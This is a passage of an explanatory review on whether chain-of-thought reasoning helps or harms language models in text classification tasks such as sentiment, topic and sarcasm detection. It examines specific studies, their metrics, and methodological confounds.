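# Overthinking in chain-of-thought reasoning: when step-by-step deliberation makes classification worse

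## What is chain-of-thought reasoning, and what counts as overthinking in classification?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning is text that a language model writes after reading a question and before giving its final answer. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so its written reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer. This helps greatly with arithmetic, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in a later step. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 100 papers and found that the large gains were mostly in mathematics and logic.

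Developers also use CoT for classification, which means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam. The benefits are much less clear here. Reasoning often barely changes accuracy, and it sometimes changes a correct label to a wrong one. Researchers call reasoning that continues past the point where it helps "overthinking".

### One review, two routes to a label

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a comparison of reasoning methods for text classification, formally defines the task as assigning a text *x* a label *y* from a finite set. In direct prediction, the model gives each possible label a probability, p(*y* | *x*), and outputs the most probable label. With CoT, the model first writes a series of reasoning steps, *z*, each of which depends on *x* and the steps before it. It then produces a label according to p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

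An invented film review reads, "Silly, loud and twenty minutes too long. I grinned the whole way through." Most readers would call it positive. If the prompt asks only for the label, a model may well output "positive". If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the model may write that the reviewer lists three faults and only one pleasure, so criticism outweighs praise. "Negative" is then the likely label, because the label depends on the reasoning *z* as well as the review *x*, and *z* is a poor summary of *x*.

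Reasoning can also correct a wrong direct answer. A model might label the text "negative" when answering directly, because of the harsh opening, but reach the correct label after writing that the last sentence reports enjoyment. An item is a flip if the model labels it differently with and without reasoning, whether the reasoning corrects an error or causes one.

A classifier that explains its label has not necessarily used chain-of-thought reasoning to choose it. In label-first prompting, the model gives the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the label. In a 2024 version of their study, Sprague and colleagues noted that label-first prompting differs only slightly from direct answering when the prompt includes worked examples.

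### Where the reasoning comes from

The simplest way to get a chain of thought (CoT) is to ask for one, with a phrase such as "think step by step". The prompt can include no solved examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). In few-shot CoT, the examples include written reasoning. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes a variant suited to labelling, in which the model first lists phrases from the text that may bear on the category.

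Asking for a direct answer does not guarantee one. *Prompting Science Report 2* reports that many recent models write out some reasoning without being asked, and that explicitly requesting it changed little for those models. An experiment can therefore show "no effect of CoT" when both conditions contained CoT. Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by recording where in the output the answer appeared.

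Reasoning models are trained to produce long chains of thought without being asked. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this works. The central method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early model of this type, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. Training the model on example outputs first fixed this, and the combination became the usual approach. The resulting models check their own work and backtrack. Hu and colleagues list overthinking among the side effects, alongside hallucination and reasoning text that misrepresents the model's internal computation.

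Some models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns reasoning on or off. Experiments can use it to isolate the effect of reasoning, which is confounded with other differences when two separate models are compared. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, compared the two settings on two models. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 with thinking off and 0.886 with it on. Every output parsed, so formatting errors do not explain the gap. For Gemma4-31B, the setting made essentially no difference. These are narrow tasks on which both models already scored close to the maximum, but the results show that newer models can also do worse when they reason.

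### Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1

Whether reasoning makes classification worse can depend on the measure. Suppose a test set has 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones. With direct prediction, a model labels all of them positive. With reasoning, it catches 8 negative reviews but mislabels 10 positive ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, but recall on negative reviews rises from 0% to 80%.

Accuracy is the share of labels that are right. It falls from 90% to 88%, a loss of 2 percentage points. F1 looks at one class at a time and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of items with a given predicted label that really belong to that class, and recall is the share of the class that the model found. The formula is

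F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With reasoning, precision on the negative class is 8/18, or 0.44, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80, which gives an F1 of 0.57. Direct prediction found no negative reviews, so its F1 on that class counts as 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so the 10 negative reviews together count as much as the 90 positive ones.

| Measure | Direct prediction | Reasoning first |
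|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| F1, positive class | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| F1, negative class | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Reasoning slightly reduced accuracy but greatly improved macro-F1, which would surely matter more to a company trying to find unhappy customers. A study that reports only one of these metrics can leave out the result a user cares about.

In the example, reasoning corrected 8 labels and spoiled 10, so accuracy fell by only 2 points even though 18 labels flipped. In general, the change in accuracy is the number of corrected labels minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of items. A change near zero can occur whether reasoning flipped no labels or corrected and spoiled many in similar numbers.

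### Wasted tokens and lost accuracy

In the literature, "overthinking" usually means reasoning that wastes time and money, but it can also mean reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut a model's reasoning after each step, force an answer from the partial text, and look for the earliest cut at which the answer is right. They count everything after that point as overthinking. If the final answer is still right, the overthinking is "verbose" and has only wasted time and money. If the final answer is wrong, the overthinking is "harmful". They also make a cut before any reasoning, so a film review that the model would have labelled correctly at once, but mislabels after reasoning, is a harmful case.

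Verbose overthinking is very common. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's provisional answer already matched its final one. This is a lot of wasted computation, but it doesn't imply a loss of accuracy. The measurement includes these tokens whether or not the final answer is correct.

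The amount of redundant reasoning is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses by overthinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, across six models, 41.1% to 74.4% of the reasoning was redundant and continuing to the end lowered accuracy by 5.64 to 13.40 points, but models with more redundancy did not necessarily lose more accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues likewise found that common early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce the harmful kind. For a classifier, extra tokens are a budgeting matter, and losing a correct label is the harder problem. From here on, "overthinking" without qualification refers to that loss.

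The step-by-step measure can overstate harmful overthinking in classification with two labels, because even a model that guesses at random will soon hit the right one. Over five independent guesses, it has a 31 in 32 chance of at least one hit, and a 15 in 32 chance of hitting the right label at some point but ending on the wrong one. The method would therefore record harmful overthinking on nearly half the items, although the model was only guessing. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random wavering should show up most in multiple-choice questions, where lucky hits are easy, whereas they found a harmful rate of 11% there and 24% for free-form answers. This is a fair defence of their own results, which come from questions about diagrams, images and mathematics, but it does not remove the problem for a task with two labels.

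A simpler measure is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy without it, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions. MM-Eureka, a model tested by Caldarella and colleagues, reached the right answer and then switched to a wrong one on 9.6% of the questions in VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Its accuracy was still slightly higher with full reasoning (76.4%) than with none (75.8%).

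### The general record up to 2024

Sprague and colleagues conducted the broadest comparison of CoT with direct answering. The first half of their study is a meta-analysis, which pools results that other researchers had published. They started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 110 that compared both kinds of prompt on the same model and dataset. These papers provided 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets, which the team sorted into 14 task categories. When a paper included several prompts, they used the best CoT prompt and the best direct-answer prompt.

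Symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin, gained an average of 14.2 points from CoT. Mathematics gained 12.3 and logical reasoning 6.9. Text classification, which covers topic, sentiment, hate speech and misinformation, is one of the remaining eleven categories. Average performance across those eleven was 56.1 without CoT and 56.8 with it. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because CoT uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct prompting the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several direct prompts. The average also includes translation, reading comprehension and many other tasks, so we can't tell from it how CoT affected classification.

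For the second half they ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The zero-shot averages were as follows.

| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" here means questions in everyday language that take more than a simple inference, such as murder mysteries. Part of the gain on knowledge questions also came from math. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output. CoT also lowered some models' scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 80.3% to 76.8% on commonsense questions, and Qwen 2 7B fell from 54.4% to 49.4% on soft reasoning. None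 of the 20 datasets was a standard sentiment or topic classification set, so this half of the study applies to classification only by analogy.

Sprague and colleagues also studied why CoT helps so much with mathematics and logic. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and then compared ways of getting an answer from it. Answering directly from the plan did not account for most of the gain. Working through the plan step by step did much better, and passing it to an external program did better still in most settings. So the main benefit of CoT comes from carrying out a calculation and keeping track of it. Classifying a film review takes very little calculation, which is a good reason to expect no gain from CoT, but a loss needs a separate explanation.

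Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, repeated the meta-analysis using a language model to extract most of the data. They collected 18,127 results for GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro from 1,737 papers, and again found that the clear gains from chain-of-thought were in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. In a check of 40 records, the extracted prompting method was right 86.3% of the time, so some comparisons are probably mislabelled, though hardly enough to produce the pattern.

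The sizes of these gains are a poor guide to current systems. Sprague and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several generations behind those of late 2026, and Park and colleagues left out reasoning models because so few results for them existed. The average gain also depends heavily on which tasks are included. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested two small older models on 25 tasks, many of them arithmetic or logical, and found mean gains of 23 and 25 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 9% to 85%. But both models did worse with CoT on two of the tasks: picking a film that resembles a given list of films, and picking the funniest misspelling of a famous name.

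## What happens to sentiment classification when a model reasons first?

Two studies have directly tested how reasoning affects sentiment analysis, the task of sorting texts by the attitude they express. One tried different prompts for classifying sentences from financial news and found that asking for reasoning lowered agreement with human labels. The other compared models with and without reasoning on film reviews, product reviews and social media comments, and reported worse results with reasoning on the reviews but better results on the comments. In many of their comparisons, something besides the reasoning also changed, so both studies are weaker evidence against deliberation than they appear.

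### Financial news under four prompts

In *Reasoning or Overthinking*, Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025) tested three OpenAI models on the Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 English sentences from financial news. Five to eight people with knowledge of finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the majority decided the label. The dataset also records the annotators' level of agreement, which was 100% for 2,262 sentences but only 50% to 65% for 627 others.

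Of the three models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general-purpose models that can answer without reasoning, and o3-mini is a reasoning model. Each received four prompts, none with worked examples. One asked for only the label. Two asked the model to think step by step before the label, for either a "short" or a "long" amount of time. The fourth, a label-first prompt, asked for the label and then one or two sentences of explanation. Vamvourellis and Mehta measured macro-F1 because 59% of the sentences are neutral and only 12% are negative. The columns give the share of annotators who agreed on the label.

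| Model and prompt | 50–65% | 66–74% | 75–99% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.561 | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o, long reasoning | 0.505 | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4o, label first | 0.560 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 0.504 | 0.591 | 0.635 | 0.776 |
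| GPT-4.1, long reasoning | 0.534 | 0.594 | 0.650 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4.1, label first | 0.537 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.830 |
| o3-mini, direct | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.648 | 0.797 |
| o3-mini, short reasoning | 0.482 | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| o3-mini, long reasoning | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.621 | 0.784 |
| o3-mini, label first | 0.542 | 0.636 | 0.684 | 0.825 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the direct prompt beat both reasoning prompts in every column. Where the annotators were unanimous, short reasoning lowered macro-F1 by 0.054 for GPT-4o and 0.114 for GPT-4.1. o3-mini reasoned internally even with the direct prompt, and its scores under that prompt resemble those of GPT-4.1 with reasoning. Reasoning did not help with difficult prose either. On the quarter of the sentences that were hardest to read, GPT-4o scored 0.732 with the direct prompt and 0.700 with long reasoning.

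Vamvourellis and Mehta conclude that the models overthink. They compare direct labelling to psychology's fast, intuitive "System 1" and reasoning to the slow, deliberate "System 2", but stress that this is only an analogy. They argue that annotators judge such sentences quickly, so a model that also answers quickly will match their labels better.

The long-reasoning prompt scored higher than the short-reasoning prompt in ten of the twelve comparisons, the opposite of what one would expect if deliberation itself lowered scores. Within a single prompt, though, longer outputs tended to have lower scores. For each model and prompt, Vamvourellis and Mehta divided the outputs into five equal groups by length. With the long-reasoning prompt, macro-F1 fell from 0.820 in the shortest group to 0.490 in the longest for GPT-4.1, from 0.812 to 0.619 for GPT-4o, and from 0.850 to 0.446 for o3-mini. They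 take this as further evidence of overthinking, but the longer outputs may have scored lower because models write more about difficult sentences.

The loss from reasoning was usually largest on sentences where annotators agreed most. GPT-4.1 with short reasoning lost 4.8 points in the group with the least agreement and 11.4 in the group with full agreement. GPT-4o with long reasoning was an exception. Its largest loss, 5.6 points, was on the most disputed sentences. Vamvourellis and Mehta suggest that reasoning may do less harm on ambiguous sentences and might even help there.

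Part of this pattern would appear even if reasoning did equal damage everywhere, because unreliable labels shrink the measured differences between methods. If a task has two labels, the recorded label is correct with probability *q*, and a model finds the correct label with probability *a*, then the model matches the recorded label with probability *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), assuming that labeling errors and model errors are independent. When reasoning lowers *a* by an amount *d*, measured accuracy falls by only (2*q* − 1)*d*. A true loss of 10 points is therefore measured as 10 points with perfect labels, but as 2 points with labels that are right 60% of the time. The smaller losses on disputed sentences don't establish that reasoning is safer there.

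GPT-4.1's overall accuracy fell with short reasoning because it mislabelled more neutral sentences. Correctly labelled neutral sentences fell from 41.0% of the whole dataset under the direct prompt to 30.4% with short reasoning, and the model labelled most of the newly missed ones "positive". Its accuracy rose slightly on positive sentences and was almost unchanged on negative ones. People also find it hard to separate positive from neutral. Vamvourellis and Mehta report that annotators agreed only 75.2% of the time on that distinction, compared with 98.7% when separating positive from negative.

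The answer options may have made this worse. None of the prompts offered "neutral" as an answer. The model had to reply YES, NO or, if it was uncertain, UNKNOWN, which counted as neutral. But a sentence can be clearly neutral, for instance if it only states where a company has its offices. A model that has just written a paragraph about a company's prospects may also answer YES or NO where it would have answered UNKNOWN without reasoning first. In that case, reasoning lowers the score partly because the model can only label a sentence neutral by saying it is uncertain.

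### The label-first prompt as a control

The label-first prompt tests whether the reasoning text caused the loss, because the model writes its explanation after the label, too late to affect it. If this prompt also lowers the score, something else must be the cause, such as the wording of the instructions.

The label-first prompt lowered the score even though it put no reasoning before the label. Where the annotators were unanimous, GPT-4o scored 0.895 with the direct prompt, 0.866 with long reasoning and 0.865 with the label first, so the label-first prompt lowered its score as much as long reasoning did. For GPT-4.1, the label-first prompt lowered the score by 6.0 points, compared with 9.1 for long reasoning and 11.4 for short reasoning.

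Subtracting the label-first loss gives a rough estimate of how much the reasoning text itself might explain. For GPT-4o, this is nothing with long reasoning and 2.4 points with short reasoning. For GPT-4.1, it is 3.1 points with long reasoning and 5.4 with short. The subtraction assumes that the wording of the reasoning prompts does as much harm as that of the label-first prompt, which nobody has tested.

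Vamvourellis and Mehta instead emphasise that the label-first prompt usually beat the reasoning prompts, and infer that it matters whether the label comes before or after the reasoning. This fits GPT-4.1, for which label-first was better in every group. It fits GPT-4o less well, since label-first beat long reasoning in two groups and lost in the other two, once by only 0.001. The order of label and explanation also can't account for the gap between label-first and direct prompting, because the label comes first in both.

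The prompts in the appendix suggest a possible cause. The direct prompt defined YES as "good for the stock price of the company in the short term", while the other three defined it as "good news". All four then asked whether the headline was good or bad for the stock price, but "good news" is a looser standard. A small new contract is good news for a company even if its share price hardly moves, so the looser wording could make the model more likely to label neutral sentences "positive".

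GPT-4.1 called neutral sentences positive in about 14% of all cases with the direct prompt and in 19% to 22% with the other three, which asked for reasoning or for the label first. Vamvourellis and Mehta speculate that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 on reasoning from models like o3-mini, but the change in the prompt's wording is a simpler explanation. Asking for an explanation may also matter in itself, because it may lead the model to favour labels that are easier to justify than "uncertain".

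One sentence from the dataset shows such a flip. It reports that an airline's traffic rose by 3.2% in January while its capacity rose by 12.2%. Every annotator called it positive, as did GPT-4o with the direct prompt. With the label-first prompt, GPT-4o answered "negative" and then explained that capacity had grown faster than traffic. It gave the same label and much the same argument when it reasoned briefly first. Since the model made the same error without reasoning first, the reason-first output alone doesn't show that reasoning caused it.

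The scores of o3-mini also suggest how much the prompt can matter. This model reasons internally before it writes anything, so its label follows hidden reasoning even under the label-first prompt. Where the annotators were unanimous, it scored 0.825 with the label-first prompt, which also asks for an explanation, and 0.797 with the direct one. This 2.8-point gain is about as large as GPT-4o's loss. The prompts may also have changed the hidden reasoning, but differences of about three points can evidently arise between prompts that all let the model reason first.

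A tighter experiment would keep the instructions and label definitions the same and change only whether the model writes the explanation or the label first. Until someone runs it, we can conclude that these prompts lowered the scores, but not how much of the drop the reasoning text caused. Its share was probably larger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4o.

### Human labels as the standard

"Negative" may also not have been wrong for the airline sentence. If an airline adds seats faster than passengers, its planes fly emptier, which tends to reduce profits. The annotators were supposed to judge how the share price would probably react in the short term, but the dataset contains no share prices. A model's answer therefore counts as correct if it matches their judgment, whether or not they were right about the market.

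Another sentence reports that a company's net sales rose by 1% to 29 million euros, and that acquisitions contributed 5.1 million of this. The annotated label is positive, and both GPT models also chose positive when they answered directly. GPT-4.1 switched to negative after short reasoning, and GPT-4o switched to neutral after long reasoning, because most or all of the growth seemed to have come from buying other companies. If none of the acquired sales counted in the previous year's total, the rest of the business had shrunk by about 17%. Vamvourellis and Mehta call this kind of reasoning economically sound, but the resulting answers are marked wrong because the annotators read the sentence more quickly.

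Reasoning also produced errors that are hard to defend. One sentence in the dataset describes a property trust that "acquires, owns, and operates" offices in four American cities. It contains no news, so the label should be neutral. After long reasoning, GPT-4o labelled it positive on the grounds that the trust was expanding, which the sentence does not report.

The measured loss therefore includes both cases where reasoning led the model to misread a sentence and cases where it led the model to read the sentence more carefully than the annotators did. Vamvourellis and Mehta examine five examples in detail, which is too few to estimate the proportion of each. The distinction doesn't matter to a company that wants to know how ordinary readers will react to a headline, because it needs a model that matches their quick reaction. A trader who wants to predict prices needs a test other than agreement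 with annotators.

FinBERT-Tone, a much smaller model trained on 10,000 labelled sentences from analysts' reports, scored 0.897 on sentences where the annotators were unanimous, slightly above the best GPT-4o score. On these clear cases, learning how people label financial text helped as much as general ability. FinBERT-Tone did far worse than GPT-4o on disputed sentences (0.436 against 0.561), and Vamvourellis and Mehta found that FinBERT models had trouble with phrases such as "smaller loss", where negative words describe an improvement.

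*Does Explicit Reasoning Help in Finance?* (2026), a study from the ICLR machine-learning conference, also points to labelling conventions. It compared direct prediction with explicit reasoning in open and commercial models on three financial tasks. Reasoning brought little or no gain in sentiment analysis and in classifying news headlines. It substantially reduced accuracy in named-entity recognition (finding the names of companies, people and places in a text and labelling each by type). The study attributes this drop mainly to a mismatch with the task's labelling conventions.

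Such conventions are partly arbitrary. For example, annotators must decide whether "Bank of England" is a single name or also contains a second name, "England", and a model cannot infer their decision by reasoning more. In the study, carefully written instructions consistently improved results, but reasoning did not. If the conventions for sentiment labels are similar, a clear definition of "neutral" might have helped GPT-4.1 more than any change in how long it reasoned.

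### Two, five and 27 classes

Thinking modes offer a way round the problem of prompt wording, because the prompt can stay the same. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested seven models with thinking on and off. They also compared five reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had built them, or with a close relative. (They cite the BlackRock study by Vamvourellis and Mehta, but under the names of other authors.)

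Huang and Wang used three datasets. IMDB film reviews are either positive or negative. Amazon product reviews fall into five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive. GoEmotions consists of social media comments labelled with 27 emotions, and they kept only comments with a single label. Every model received prompts with 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 labelled examples. The study reports 504 configurations, which cover twelve pairs of models or settings, three datasets and seven numbers of examples.

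Film reviews are scored by F1 and the other two by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to class size, so common classes count for more than they do in macro-F1. The table shows the average change in score, in points, calculated from the individual results. "Best" means each model or setting used the number of examples that gave it the highest score.

| Comparison | Film reviews (2 classes) | Product reviews (5) | Emotions (27) |
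|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning model against base model, no examples | −5.9 | −7.6 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning model against base model, best | −1.3 | −5.2 | +2.0 |
| Thinking on against off, no examples | +0.5 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Thinking on against off, best | −0.3 | −3.0 | +3.4 |

On film reviews, none of the five reasoning models beat its base model, with or without examples. But turning thinking on or off in the same model hardly changed the score, and without examples, five of the seven models did slightly better with thinking on.

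The second comparison is much better evidence about deliberation. The reasoning models in the first comparison were DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from it, which DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1's output. This training changes the whole network, so it could make a model worse at labelling reviews even if the model wrote no reasoning. The distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.3 points lower than the original on film reviews, but the training, the reasoning or both may have caused the drop.

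Film reviews also leave the models almost no room to improve. With thinking off and no examples, all seven scored between 94.8 and 98.2. The test set is small too. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) used 30% of 1,447 reviews for testing, or about 434, and the later study appears to use the same data. Thinking changed scores by −0.9 to +2.1 points, which on a set of that size means between four reviews lost and nine gained. Chance could produce most of that difference. Thinking also took 2.5 to 12 times as long, so it was mainly a waste of time on this task.

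On product reviews, thinking without examples raised scores by an average of half a point, but the effect varied widely between models. It lowered the score of Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, by 10.2 points and raised that of Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, by 12.2. With examples, Magistral scored 0.9 points lower with thinking on than with it off. For Qwen3 32B, examples mattered far more than thinking did, raising its score from 75.7 to 89.0 with thinking off and from 74.9 to 84.8 with it on.

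Six of the seven models classified the 27 emotions better with thinking on, and most of them still gained from thinking when given examples. Qwen3 14B rose from 36.1 to 42.6 without examples and from 40.3 to 47.0 with the best number of examples. Magistral had the largest gain, 16.0 points, which Huang and Wang quote in their abstract. Part of that gain came from Magistral's unusually low score of 22.0 with thinking off. Examples raised that score to 35.0 and cut the gain from thinking to 8.8 points.

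Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning becomes more useful as the number of classes grows. They argue that a binary label depends on the dominant impression, which a model can misjudge by giving too much weight to small faults, whereas telling disappointment from sadness requires a closer look at context. This is plausible, but three datasets cannot establish a trend, especially when they also differ in subject, length and difficulty. The averages also don't rise steadily with the number of classes. The thinking modes gained half a point on both two classes and five, and the reasoning models fell further behind on five classes than on two.

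The thinking-mode results show that reasoning can help with a fine-grained emotion task and need not hurt a simple one. The newest models in either this study or the BlackRock one date from the first half of 2025, so the effects may differ in size for the models of late 2026.

### The 19.9-point drop

The most striking loss in Huang and Wang is on film reviews, where DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, scored 97.9 without examples and the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0, which is 19.9 points lower. This pair accounts for most of the average loss of 5.9 points in the table above. Without it, the average loss is 2.4 points.

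There are good reasons to doubt that R1 misjudged so many film reviews. The smallest distilled version in the study, with 8 billion parameters to R1's 671 billion, scored 92.2 on the same task. According to Huang and Wang's 2025 paper, R1 itself scored 99.31% when given five examples, which means three errors on 434 reviews. If 78.0 is close to R1's accuracy without examples, it made about 92 fewer errors with them. R1 is a reasoning model with or without examples, so reasoning alone cannot explain the low score.

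The rival explanation is output-format failure. If the program that checks the model's answer against the correct label can't find a label in the expected place, it may record an error even though the model judged the review correctly. Huang and Wang asked for JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, and told the models to include "the sentiment and the explanation", but they did not specify the field names. A model that called the sentiment field "rating" might have judged the review correctly and still been marked wrong.

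The examples would have fixed this. Each of the five showed a review followed by an answer in the exact format, with a "sentiment" field and an empty explanation, so they contained no reasoning. A large language model hardly needs examples to learn that praise is positive, but it may well need one to learn which field names a program expects.

The prompt's setup was also a particular problem for R1. Huang and Wang put all their instructions in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's message. The user's message held only the review and a cue for the output. DeepSeek advised against this for R1 and recommended putting every instruction in the user's message. NVIDIA's page for a later version of R1 lists system prompt support as a new feature. If the system prompt had too little effect on the original model, R1 may not have followed the required format.

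Guides differ on whether DeepSeek's reasoning model supports JSON output. New API's *deepseek reasoning chat*, an undated third-party guide, lists it as unsupported, while DeepSeek's own later guide, *Reasoning Model*, lists it as supported. The restriction may have applied when Huang and Wang ran their tests, but the guides don't show whether it did.

The averages across all 504 configurations also point to failures that have little to do with sentiment. For film reviews, Huang and Wang report a mean F1 of 91.5 (standard deviation 20.8) for the 84 configurations without reasoning and 86.7 (standard deviation 25.7) for the 84 with it. Because F1 cannot exceed 100, means this high and standard deviations this large are possible only if some configurations scored below 50, which is roughly what random guessing would achieve on a balanced test set. For example, the figures without reasoning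 would result if seven or eight configurations scored near 25 and the rest near 98.

Yet every model without reasoning scored at least 94.8 both with no examples and with its best number of examples, so the very low scores must come from prompts with other numbers of examples. A model that labels 95% of reviews correctly is unlikely to lose that ability when it sees 20 or 30 labelled ones. More likely, its output became unreadable, perhaps because dozens of long reviews were more text than the model could process. The scores alone don't prove that the output was unreadable, because a model that began to call nearly everything negative would also get a very low F1.

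These collapses affect the study's overall result. Averaged over all numbers of examples, models with reasoning scored 4.8 points lower on film reviews. But across the same twelve pairs, the average difference was only 2.2 points without examples and 0.7 with the best number of examples. Much of the 4.8-point gap probably comes from configurations that collapsed, both with and without reasoning.

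There is also evidence against a simple formatting problem in R1's case. R1 received the same kind of prompt for the other datasets. Without examples, it scored 78.3 on product reviews, only 3.3 points below DeepSeek-V3, and 42.8 on emotions, 3.7 points above DeepSeek-V3. If R1 habitually ignored the system prompt or chose the wrong field names, it should have failed on those tasks too. The problem seems to have been specific to the film reviews, or even to that one run.

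The timing is also odd. Without examples, R1 took 20.9 times as long as V3 on film reviews, but only 1.1 times as long on product reviews. Very long reasoning could explain the delay, but so could a busy server, since both models ran over the internet. If R1 reasoned for so long that it hit a length limit before giving a label, that would be both overthinking and unreadable output. It would still differ from reasoning its way to the wrong label, and a higher limit might fix it.

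In 2025, Huang and Wang treated R1's large average improvement from examples as a strength of its "full reasoning architecture". That average depends heavily on the same low film-review score that the later study presents as a downside of reasoning. The two papers also report identical R1 scores on product reviews after rounding, which suggests that the later study reused the earlier runs.

Others can probably find out what happened, because Huang and Wang (2025), in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis Dataset*, published the models' predictions alongside the correct labels, and they also released the code and results of the later study. Counting the film reviews for which R1 gave no readable label would show how much of the 19.9 points reflects wrong judgements. Without that count, the figure is not good evidence that reasoning makes a model misread film reviews.

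## Which other text classification tasks gain or lose from reasoning?

Outside sentiment analysis, the effect of reasoning varies even more. It has helped most models sort news stories by topic, but it lowered one model's score by almost ten points on stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes something). On a sarcasm detection test, it raised one model's macro-F1 by 21 points and lowered another's by 10. Several of the biggest changes seem to reflect how readily a model gives a certain label rather than how well it tells the classes apart.

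### Nine models on five datasets

In TextReasoningBench, the widest comparison on text classification, Guo and colleagues tested nine models on five datasets. AG News contains news stories on four topics. TREC-QC contains questions, which the model sorts into six types by the answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. SemEval-2018 contains tweets that are ironic or not, and iSarcasmEval contains tweets that are sarcastic or not.

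All models received the same basic prompt, which contained the list of labels and an instruction to choose exactly one, but no worked examples. For chain-of-thought, the prompt added "Let's think step by step". A long-reasoning version raised the limit from 512 tokens to 2,048 and encouraged the model to check its work. The table shows the average change in macro-F1 points from direct prediction, calculated from the individual results. The four small models are GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The five large ones are GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max.

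| Dataset (classes) | CoT, small models | CoT, large models | Long reasoning, large models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News topics (4) | +3.5 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Question types (6) | −6.1 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Film reviews (2) | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Irony (2) | +8.2 | −0.4 | +2.4 |
| Sarcasm (2) | +7.5 | +1.3 | +5.1 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that large models benefit more reliably from reasoning, and that reasoning helps more with subjective tasks than with objective ones. They count film reviews, irony and sarcasm as subjective, but film reviews don't fit the pattern. Reasoning barely changed the scores there, which agrees with the thinking-mode results on IMDB reviews.

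The effect of chain-of-thought varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. On question-type classification, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 by 11.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 3.3. The percentages in the paper's text can also mislead because they are relative. Llama's 9.9-point fall on sarcasm, from 62.1 to 52.2, appears as a reduction of about 16%.

Some of the smaller differences may be chance. The paper lists 7,600 news stories but labels the results as coming from a subset, and the scores are consistent with a subset of 500. With 500 items and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues say they ran every configuration five times at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the model's choice of words fairly random. Yet many results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini have a standard deviation of exactly zero, which suggests they come from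 a single run.

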